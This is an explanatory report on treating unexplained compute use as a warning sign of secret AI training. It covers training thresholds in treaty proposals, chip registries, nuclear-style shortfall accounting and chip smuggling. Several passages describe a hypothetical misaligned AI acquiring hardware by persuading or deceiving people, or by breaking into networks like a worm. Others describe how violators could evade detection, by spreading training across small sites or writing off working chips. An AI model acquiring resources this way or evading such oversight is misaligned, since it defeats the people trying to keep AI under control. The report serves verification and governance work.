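# Unexplained large-scale compute use as a warning sign of dangerous AI development

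## What unexplained compute is and why it could signal danger

Compute is the processing work that computer chips do, or their capacity to do it. It is unexplained, or unaccounted, when records or sensors show that it exists but no declared owner, site or purpose explains it. Training the most capable AI models takes computing on an industrial scale. Under several proposals, a large amount of unexplained compute would therefore be treated as a warning sign of a secret AI project, or of an AI system that has escaped its developers' control, and would lead to a response such as an inspection or a halt to training. A condition of this kind, agreed in advance, is called a trigger.

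Suppose an electricity company reports a building that draws 130 megawatts (MW) day and night, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and no company or government has declared it as a data centre. That is roughly enough power to run 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hidden sites of this size and concludes that one would be hard to run on the sea floor, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. An ordinary industrial building would be much easier to use because equipment comes in ordinary shipments and the staff attract no attention, though the finished site may be easier to find than one under water.

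### Chips, FLOP and megawatts

A cluster is a set of chips that a fast network joins into a single system, usually inside one data centre because moving data over long distances takes time. Engineers measure its work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications, on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Because data centres mix many kinds of chip, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same processing power.

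Those chips do two main kinds of AI work. In training, the cluster passes enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it performs well. Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips for inference, but a popular service runs a great many copies at once and fills whole data centres with them. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Even within research and development, most of its 2024 compute went to experiments and not to final training runs. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks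 the hardware and data behind AI.)

How long would the building need to train a large model? An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that 40% of that speed does useful work, a share that engineers call utilisation. Then:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

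A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With a tenth of the chips, the same run takes ten times as long.

| H100s | Power for the servers | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 290 | 1,450 |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | 3 | 14 |

The power column is calculated from an Nvidia figure cited by Sastry and colleagues, which puts the draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts a chip. That figure leaves out networking, storage and cooling, so a site with 100,000 H100s would draw somewhat more than 130 MW at its grid connection. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they need less power for the same computing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents and 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end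 of 2023, and about 1.7 million and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A 130 MW site would hold about 67,000 H100-equivalents at the 2023 ratio and about 119,000 at the 2025 ratio. An estimate of computing power based on electricity use, made without knowing which chips are inside, is likely to be off by a similar factor.

No model in Epoch AI's data had passed 10²⁶ FLOP before February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The Grok-3 estimate, in the public table *Compute-intensive models*, is based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the same number as in the imagined building. At the rate above, such a cluster would have needed about 134 days to do that much computation.

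The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than its predecessor. Actual runs have probably grown faster than the public record, which is best read as a lower bound. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Epoch gives no figure for several of the later "reasoning" models, because their heavy use of compute at inference breaks the link between test scores and training compute that it would otherwise use to make an estimate. Epoch extrapolates that there will be around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, so a run of that size is still a major undertaking but no longer a record.

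Buildings have also grown quickly, though more slowly than training runs. The largest site in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. The largest known site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million. The undeclared building's size alone would once have made it impossible to overlook. Now it has about a fifteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, and dozens of declared sites are at least as big as it is.

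### What might be behind it

The most studied possibility is that a developer or a state is training a model in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, and they assume the likely violator is a well-resourced government. They expect such a government to avoid using a single large building. If an agreement banned large training runs, a violator could link many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each over long-distance networks. Twenty such sites would equal the 130 MW building, but each would draw a little over 6 MW, an unremarkable load for a factory. Detecting the violation would then require spotting a pattern across sites, because no single site would look unusual.

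People might also be acting for a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might want hardware to run more copies of itself or train a successor. It cannot sign a lease, but people could do so on its behalf if they were persuaded, paid or deceived about who the customer was. This is conjecture, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts persuasion among the capabilities associated with loss of control. The schemes that Scher, Thiergart and others have designed against governments may not suit this case, because the tenant might be a small company with money, proper paperwork and no known connection to AI research.

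An AI system might also obtain computing power on its own, by breaking into machines or renting them under a false identity. Sastry and colleagues, writing before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, described a model that could spread through networks like a computer worm. In such cases, the chips may all be where their owner says they are, with only the work they are doing left unexplained. A search for hidden sites would miss this, but the owner's usage and energy records might reveal it, and Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring both to detect intruders.

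All of these could produce the same 130 MW reading, but so could harmless activities. Cryptocurrency mines run at a similarly steady load, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports from government data that single mines in the United States reach 500 MW. Smelters also run day and night. A lawful but classified government project would have AI chips and a reason to keep them secret. Even proof that the building was full of AI chips would not settle the matter, because Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI.

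The reading sets an upper limit on the site's computing power. If the hardware is H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's could not finish in much less than five months, so an investigator who sees the load begin knows roughly how long they have to find out more.

### Why watch compute at all

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better target for governance than the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) for four reasons. It is detectable, since a large cluster needs a building, cooling and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm stays available to everyone. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography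 machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. More training compute also tends to produce more capable models, so Scholefield and colleagues describe compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

The four properties help much less in some of the situations above than in others. Only whoever possesses the chips can deny others the use of them. A cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer or an intruding AI system, but no higher authority can cut off a government that trains in secret on its own chips. Quantifiability holds only for chips that someone can reach and count. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner. Most of these may be in the racks of small, ordinary firms, but some compute is then always unaccounted for, and an alarm triggered by any discrepancy would go off constantly.

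Monitoring compute can also miss dangerous AI development. Sastry and colleagues concede that operators may put data centres underground or inside other industrial plants, that spreading training over many sites would weaken the argument that compute is detectable, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some narrow but dangerous models never needed much. The absence of unusual electricity use is therefore weak evidence that no dangerous development is under way. The reason to monitor compute is that it leaves more traces than the alternatives do.

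Those traces come in several kinds. Chip records, from the factory through sale to installation, show who ought to have the hardware and how much is missing. Satellite images, building permits and electricity data show where a large site might be; Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, draws on images and permits. Finer power measurements can indicate what sort of work is going on. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) identified training in simulated data from the pattern its repeated steps produce in a facility's power draw, but their method needs a meter at the site, which an undeclared building would not have. Cloud records show who rents the chips and sometimes for what. Older methods of investigation can supplement these. For training spread over many sites, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends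 financial and procurement intelligence, similar to the way bank investigators look for large payments split into small ones, and adds that inspecting one site can expose the rest.

### A trigger that rivals could share

Physical evidence is also useful when the parties distrust each other. A laboratory has a commercial reason to call a competitor's model dangerous, and a government has a strategic reason to accuse a rival of running a secret project, so listeners discount both claims, sometimes rightly. But a sceptic can send their own people to measure the load on a power line. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes a similar case for verification in general, arguing that an internationally accepted technical method could help build a "common, trusted source of information" about AI and so lower the risk of an arms race.

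It is less clear how much of the evidence rivals could share. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish what a state can learn alone, through satellites and espionage, from what it can learn only with the other side's help. A state acting alone can see in broad terms how a rival is investing in chips and power, but it cannot reliably see what the chips are computing, which it would need to know to tell a secret training run from a busy cloud business. They rate an agreement on "computational emergency detection and response" as not verifiable today and "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort.

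So two governments could agree that the building draws 130 MW and still disagree about what it is for. Setting the trigger in advance removes at least one part of that dispute, since neither government would know yet whose building would exceed it. They would have no common figure to start from, because the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

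## Deciding how much compute should raise an alarm

Someone watching the 130 MW building from outside could not tell when a training run passed either end of that range. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after seven hours and 10²⁷ FLOP after about 290 days, but the load on the power line might look much the same throughout. The designers of an alarm therefore have to decide what to count before they pick a number. They could count the total FLOP that goes into one model, the chips in a cluster, or the chips in an undeclared cluster.

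### What to count

Of the three measures, total training FLOP is the best guide to what a model might be able to do, and it treats all hardware alike. But only the developer knows the figure. An outsider who knows the number of chips and how long they have been running can calculate only an upper bound. A limit on total FLOP therefore suits developers who declare their training runs and can show an auditor their records.

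A cluster, by contrast, exists before training starts. Its owner must construct a building and connect it to the grid, so a rule about size gives inspectors some time to act. But such a rule mostly flags lawful businesses, and more of them every year. Two years ago, an alarm set at the size of the imagined building would have flagged only the largest site in the world, but it would now flag dozens of declared ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and perform 2 × 10²² FLOP per second, 200 times the speed of the imagined building.

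The natural way to design an alarm for unexplained compute is to count only undeclared clusters above some minimum size. Nobody needs to know what the chips are computing, because the missing declaration is itself the anomaly. This works only if honest owners have somewhere to declare their chips and nearly all of them do it. If the minimum is very low, every university laboratory that forgets a form would set off the alarm, but if it is high, a violator could build just below it.

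### The limits in the main proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits. The draft agreement, written at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

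That ban would cover models that are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so no one could lawfully train either again. They say the limit should be low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and setting it too high could do enormous harm.

Koopmanschap and Barten have compiled the compute thresholds in three other proposals from 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would each require a licence for runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁷. The European Union's AI Act, which is law, also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

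| Rule | Total training compute | Hardware | What crossing the line sets off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Monitored from 10²² FLOP, banned above 10²⁴ | 16 H100-equivalents | Approval and monitoring, then a ban; larger clusters must be in a monitored facility |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | A ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licensed from 10²⁵ FLOP, banned above 10²⁷ | Licensed from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, banned above 10¹⁹ (about 100 and 10,000 H100s) | A licence, then a ban |
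| Aguirre | Licensed from 10²⁵ FLOP, banned above 10²⁷ | Licensed from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, banned above 10²⁰ (about 1,000 and 100,000 H100s) | A licence, then a ban |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, then duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents |

The four treaty proposals set limits for inspectors to verify, while the EU figure creates a legal presumption that a developer may contest. None of the five figures is an emergency trigger. The EU presumption applies only to models offered on the European market, so it would not cover a model that its developer kept secret.

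Limits on hardware speed can matter more than the limits on total compute that accompany them. Under the limits that Miotti and colleagues propose, the fastest permitted cluster would take about eight years at 40% utilisation to reach the maximum of 10²⁷ FLOP. Anyone who wanted to exceed that total sooner would first have to exceed the speed limit, and hardware is easier to see than total compute.

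The MIRI draft comes closest to treating unexplained compute as a trigger. A room with 20 undeclared H100s would breach it whatever the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits that one party can demand at short notice) to find such rooms. If the coalition found a project working towards superintelligence, it would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project by other means. But the draft's main text does not tie any of these steps to a particular number of missing or undeclared chips.

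According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre proposes measures for finding hidden sites. Under either proposal, the imagined building might stay undiscovered unless someone noticed that its chips had gone missing in transit.

### Why hidden capacity is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing any such limit into three problems. *Escape from control* happens when a data centre that inspectors already monitor carries out forbidden training. *Uncontrolled acquisition* happens when newly made chips never arrive at a monitored site. *Hidden capacity* consists of existing chips that no one has brought under monitoring. The imagined building is an example of hidden capacity, as is most of what an alarm for unexplained compute is meant to find.

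They expect governments to be able to manage escape and acquisition even if the limits have to come down, because each has a crude, expensive remedy that always works, whatever the size of the violation. Inspectors who cannot tell what a monitored site is doing can cut its power. Governments that lose track of new chips can stop the factories, of which there are few. Only three companies, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

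Enforcers have to find a site before they can cut its power. As the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, the site gets smaller, employs fewer people and looks more like its neighbours. The number of places to check also rises. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They estimate that satellite images stop being dependable for finding sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would not rule out a site of up to 100,000 escaping detection if its owner were actively hiding it.

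The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single piece of open research, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. At 40% utilisation, a violator willing to train for a year would need about 80 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 800 to reach 10²⁵ and 80,000 to reach 10²⁷. Only the 10²⁷ limit would force such a violator to exceed the 10,000 figure and build something that outsiders could expect to find. Governments would have to rely mainly on chip records and informants to enforce the lower limits.

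The lower limits may still be reasonable. A treaty could ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require everyone with more than 16 H100s to declare them, and reserve the alarm for undeclared clusters of 10,000 or more. Between 16 and 10,000 H100s, a more than 600-fold range, the parties would have a rule but no reliable way to detect violations from outside.

The search for hidden computing capacity would take the most effort at the start of an agreement. If governments then tracked every new chip from the factory, no more could be diverted to hidden sites, and the undeclared stock could only shrink as searchers found chips or the chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten still advise against putting all the research effort into detection, because work on the other two problems may produce results sooner.

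### How a threshold ages

Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of capability threefold each year. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today, then:

compute needed after t years = C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a job that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A job that now needs all 100,000 chips in the imagined building would need only 16 of them in about eight years, even if chips got no faster. A fixed limit would therefore allow models that are more dangerous each year, while a limit lowered as algorithms improve would soon cover clusters too small for outsiders to find.

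Progress also comes in jumps that the average conceals. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty could schedule annual reductions to keep up with a steady trend, but a jump might come without warning. The MIRI draft therefore restricts training and also research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think interviews and whistleblowers could verify compliance, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But restricting research lacks the main advantage of regulating compute, because papers and code are much easier to hide than a data centre.

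Training spread over many sites raises a different problem. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires a fast network. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their results, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (weights), on a trillion tokens (fragments of text), using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is a tiny fraction of the compute used for Grok 4, but six times the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft.

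A violator could evade a limit on the size of single clusters by splitting training across several of them. One group of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Five such groups working together could reach it in one year, or somewhat longer given the slow connections between them, without any group exceeding the limit. Each group would have to hold a full copy of the model, which restricts the model's size. A violator with several thousand chips at each site could train a much larger model.

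Koopmanschap and Barten avoid the problem in principle by counting hidden chips together, so a violation is possible whenever the total is large enough. In practice, an investigator who finds one room of 16 chips doesn't know whether there are four more such rooms. Several of the proposals, including the MIRI draft, would also limit how fast chips can exchange data with the outside world. That could make training spread across sites much slower, but only on chips that the authorities had been able to modify, and hidden chips may not be among them.

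A limit on single training runs also misses most experiments, and a developer can learn a great deal from those. In 29 days, the imagined building could do a hundred separate runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, all within the limits of Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute even harder to count. A model attempts a task many times, and training then strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Much of the compute is inference used to produce the attempts, so an auditor has to decide how much of it to count as training. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Miotti and colleagues give no number for further training and would instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

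Inference after training can also matter, because recent models give better answers when they use more compute on each question. Scher and colleagues concede that this trend could weaken their agreement. They add that controls on training will no longer be enough once someone has trained a model dangerous to run. An alarm that ignored inference would also miss about half of the activity at a company like OpenAI.

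One alternative is to limit the share of compute that goes to research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, favours such limits. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with him, give the example of requiring companies to devote 80% of their compute to customers and at most 20% to research and development. Someone inside the company would have to check how the compute was divided. An alarm based on undeclared hardware wouldn't need that check, since a hidden chip counts the same whether it is training a model, running one or testing an idea.

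### How fast a hidden project could advance

How large a hidden cluster the world can tolerate depends on what its owner could do with it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, tries to estimate that size. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can audit.

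A supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In one version of the story, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That is only 0.25% of the total, but five times the compute in the imagined building.

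*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a slightly higher share, 1.5%. According to the post, the scenario's creators calculate that it would take a project with that much compute "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give China a decisive advantage.

The delay is so long because the scenario treats compute as a main driver of progress, and the hidden project has very little of it. About half of the world's chips in the scenario are used for AI research, so the open projects together have about 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one. The agreement protects that lead by letting the stock of chips grow while holding back new algorithms, because a hidden project could use a stolen algorithm at once but would still lack the open projects' chips.

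The estimates depend heavily on those restrictions. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a task that needed 100 million chips at the start would need only 500,000 about five years later. Members of the Plan A team disagreed with each other about covert projects while writing it, and they still consider the estimates very uncertain.

The number of chips in the story, at least, is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. This shows that smugglers can move about as many chips as the story's hidden project has, despite export controls. It doesn't imply that anyone has gathered the chips into a secret project.

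At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. Plan A expects the world to outpace a hidden project of this size for ten years, yet the project would break every training limit in the table within two months. In Plan A, the danger depends on how much compute the hidden project has relative to the open ones, and a small enough share gives the rest of the world time to prepare. Scher and colleagues reject that reasoning because they believe anyone who built superintelligence would threaten everyone, so they judge the risk by the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

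The ratio is a sensible guide as long as the open projects are ahead and the agreement holds. It is little reassurance if a modest cluster is enough to cause a catastrophe. An investigator who has found one unexplained building and doesn't know the total can't use it, so an absolute number is more practical for an alarm.

The alarm threshold should also depend on the response it triggers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes Plan A, under which the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If either government detected a breach of the deal, it would withhold permission and destroy its rival's data centres. Someone would still have to decide whether an unexplained 130 MW load was a breach, and Forethought questions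 whether the parties could detect violations quickly and reliably enough. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is a good reason to demand an explanation and send inspectors, but a poor reason to destroy data centres. A cluster of 100,000 is also a poor reason to destroy them until someone has established what is inside.

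## Counting the chips and measuring what is missing

Chip records can narrow down what is inside a suspicious building before anyone visits it. If the imagined site holds 100,000 AI chips, a factory made them and somebody bought, shipped and signed for them. A complete registry of who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is would show how many are unaccounted for. If only 20,000 were missing worldwide, the building would have to contain mostly something else, such as cryptocurrency-mining machines. Nobody is known to keep such a registry, and public estimates are too rough to show how many chips are missing.

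### From the factory to the scrapyard

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, though only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. The few factories are the natural place to start. Besides making the processors, TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins each one to its memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A registry could then follow each chip in roughly six steps:

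1. **Fabrication.** TSMC reports how many silicon wafers it processed and how many working processors it cut from them.
2. **Memory and packaging.** The memory makers report how many memory stacks they shipped, which gives a cross-check. If a chip design uses six stacks, 600,000 stacks are enough for 100,000 chips. A packaging plant that reports only 90,000 has to explain where the other 60,000 stacks went.
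3. **Identity.** Each finished chip gets a serial number and a secret cryptographic key with which it can prove which chip it is.
4. **Sale and shipment.** A chip usually passes through a server maker, and often a distributor, on its way to a data centre. Buyer and seller both report each transfer, so a missing report leaves a mismatch.
5. **Installation.** The owner confirms that the chip is running at a stated address, and inspectors check a sample.
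6. **Resale, repair and destruction.** The entry follows the chip to each new owner and closes only when someone has confirmed that the chip no longer exists.

The last step, tracking discarded chips, is easy to neglect. If 2% of a country's million chips failed each year, their owners would throw away 20,000, twice as many as a hidden 10,000-chip cluster would need. Anyone who could write off working chips as broken would have a steady supply, and the records would not show them as missing.

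The count also depends on which event the registry records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. An official who counted approvals as deliveries would have overestimated the number of chips in China by nearly 880,000.

The chain is hardest to follow between the server maker and the data centre. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By December 2026 he had acknowledged the smuggling, telling senators that the smuggled chips come "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising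 Senate hearing* (2026). A manufacturer knows its direct customers well but knows little about the companies they sell to, and may never have heard of the buyers after that.

The installation step failed with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia stopped selling to it in the summer of 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. With a registry, a blocked inspection would at least produce a list of unconfirmed serial numbers. The blocked inspection would not prove that anyone had moved the chips, since a company may have commercial reasons to keep inspectors out.

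### How nuclear inspectors calculate a shortfall

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done similar bookkeeping for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors work out how much ought to be there and compare it with what the operator can measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". Applied to the chips in one country, the sum is:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing count

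Departures include exports and destroyed chips. Each of the four figures has an error, and if the errors are independent they combine like this:

error of the difference = √(opening error² + arrivals error² + departures error² + closing error²)

Take an invented country with about a million chips, whose officials count its stock to within about half a percent:

| Entry | Chips | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
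| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Arrivals | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Exported or destroyed | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Closing count | 1,140,000 | 5,700 |
| Missing | 10,000 | 8,100 |

The shortfall would be enough for a cluster at the 10,000 threshold, but it is only 1.2 times its standard error. Random counting errors alone would produce a gap that large about one year in nine. If inspectors acted only on gaps of more than three standard errors, a common convention in measurement, someone could take 24,000 chips without prompting them to act. Repeated mistakes are worse because errors in the same direction do not cancel. If a clerk overstates arrivals by the same amount each year, the gap grows every year.

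Japan had this problem at its Tokai plant, which had been separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel since 1977. In January 2003 the government disclosed that the plant's output over 25 years was 206 kg less than the fuel should have yielded, a shortfall of about 3% of nearly seven tonnes. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one nuclear weapon, so the shortfall would have been enough for 25. Within months officials had attributed most of it to plutonium that went out with the waste or decayed into another element, americium, which reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg.

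That remainder was less than 1% of all the plutonium the plant had handled, which is a good result for measurements of a radioactive liquid in pipes and tanks, but it was enough for seven weapons. In 2004 the IAEA judged that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. At a fuel factory on the same site, an earlier gap of about 70 kg had turned out to be mostly plutonium dust stuck inside sealed work cabinets, and the operator had to take equipment apart to recover it.

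An innocent shortfall can therefore be large and take years to explain. Japan could explain its shortfall because inspectors had access to the plant and its records. A government that found 59 kg missing from a rival's plant, with no such access, would have had no reason to believe that the material had gone into waste.

Chips should be much easier to account for than plutonium solution. Nuclear inspectors already distinguish plants that process loose material from those that hold countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Inspectors can count the assemblies exactly, so the expected shortfall is zero. Chips are countable too, and a well-run registry would show how many were missing and list their serial numbers. The errors in the table are for a country that estimates its stock. A country that scanned every chip could reduce them to nearly zero, apart from those caused by fraud and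 lost paperwork.

The exception is the opening stock, the millions of chips that owners have already installed and that no registry followed from the factory. Under most of the treaty proposals, owners would declare these chips when the agreement began. If an owner left out 10,000 of them, no shortfall would appear later, because those chips would be missing from the opening figure and every count afterwards. Inspectors could catch the omission only by comparing the declarations with old production and sales records.

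### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

Epoch AI has tried to build that comparison from public evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten summarise the result:

| Holder | Chips (millions) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

They call these units chips, although Epoch AI's data is in H100-equivalents and the table probably is too. A registry would list physical chips, so its total would differ.

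Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Their share was equivalent to about 14 million H100s. These companies already keep detailed inventories, so a registry could cover most of the total with their reports and then focus on the remaining owners.

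The chips in the "other" category would fill the imagined building more than 33 times. They include chips owned by smaller companies that Epoch AI could name and by owners it could not, and may include any that governments bought for classified work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that it has no complete breakdown of ownership.

Much less is publicly known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold only about three million chips, or 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. Outsiders can therefore identify who owns most of the world's AI chips, but not which buildings they are in.

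A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of the 20.2 million total, so a count with an error of 1% could miss two of them. To notice a missing cluster of 10,000, the size at which satellite searches start to become unreliable, the count would have to be accurate to within 0.05%. Epoch AI's method was never meant to be that precise. It starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, divides the money among them using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the result against what each company reports spending. An error of only 5% in the total would amount to about a million H100-equivalents.

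The count omits some hardware. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, which it considers few compared with Google's and Amazon's. The ownership series also stops at the end of 2025, so it lacks all of 2026's production. Anyone who used it as a baseline in late 2026 would be subtracting chips located in 2026 from the stock that existed at the end of 2025.

### What smuggling does to the count

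Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smuggled chips typically go through a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which imports them lawfully, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, so a single delivery could equip a cluster at the alarm threshold. Sales data would still show a customer in Malaysia, so many smuggled chips are probably in the "other" category rather than the Chinese one.

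Estimates of the total vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They had to rely largely on press reports about individual deals. Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 is also uncertain. The difference between the low and high ends of its range would be enough to fill the imagined building 13 times.

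A separate Financial Times investigation, which Transformer cites, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the MIRI draft, that is 32,000 chips, or nearly 130,000 a year at the same pace. This is close to the 140,000 estimate, though for a different year, and black-market prices would lower the number. An investigator can't use any of these estimates to determine whether a particular building is full of smuggled chips.

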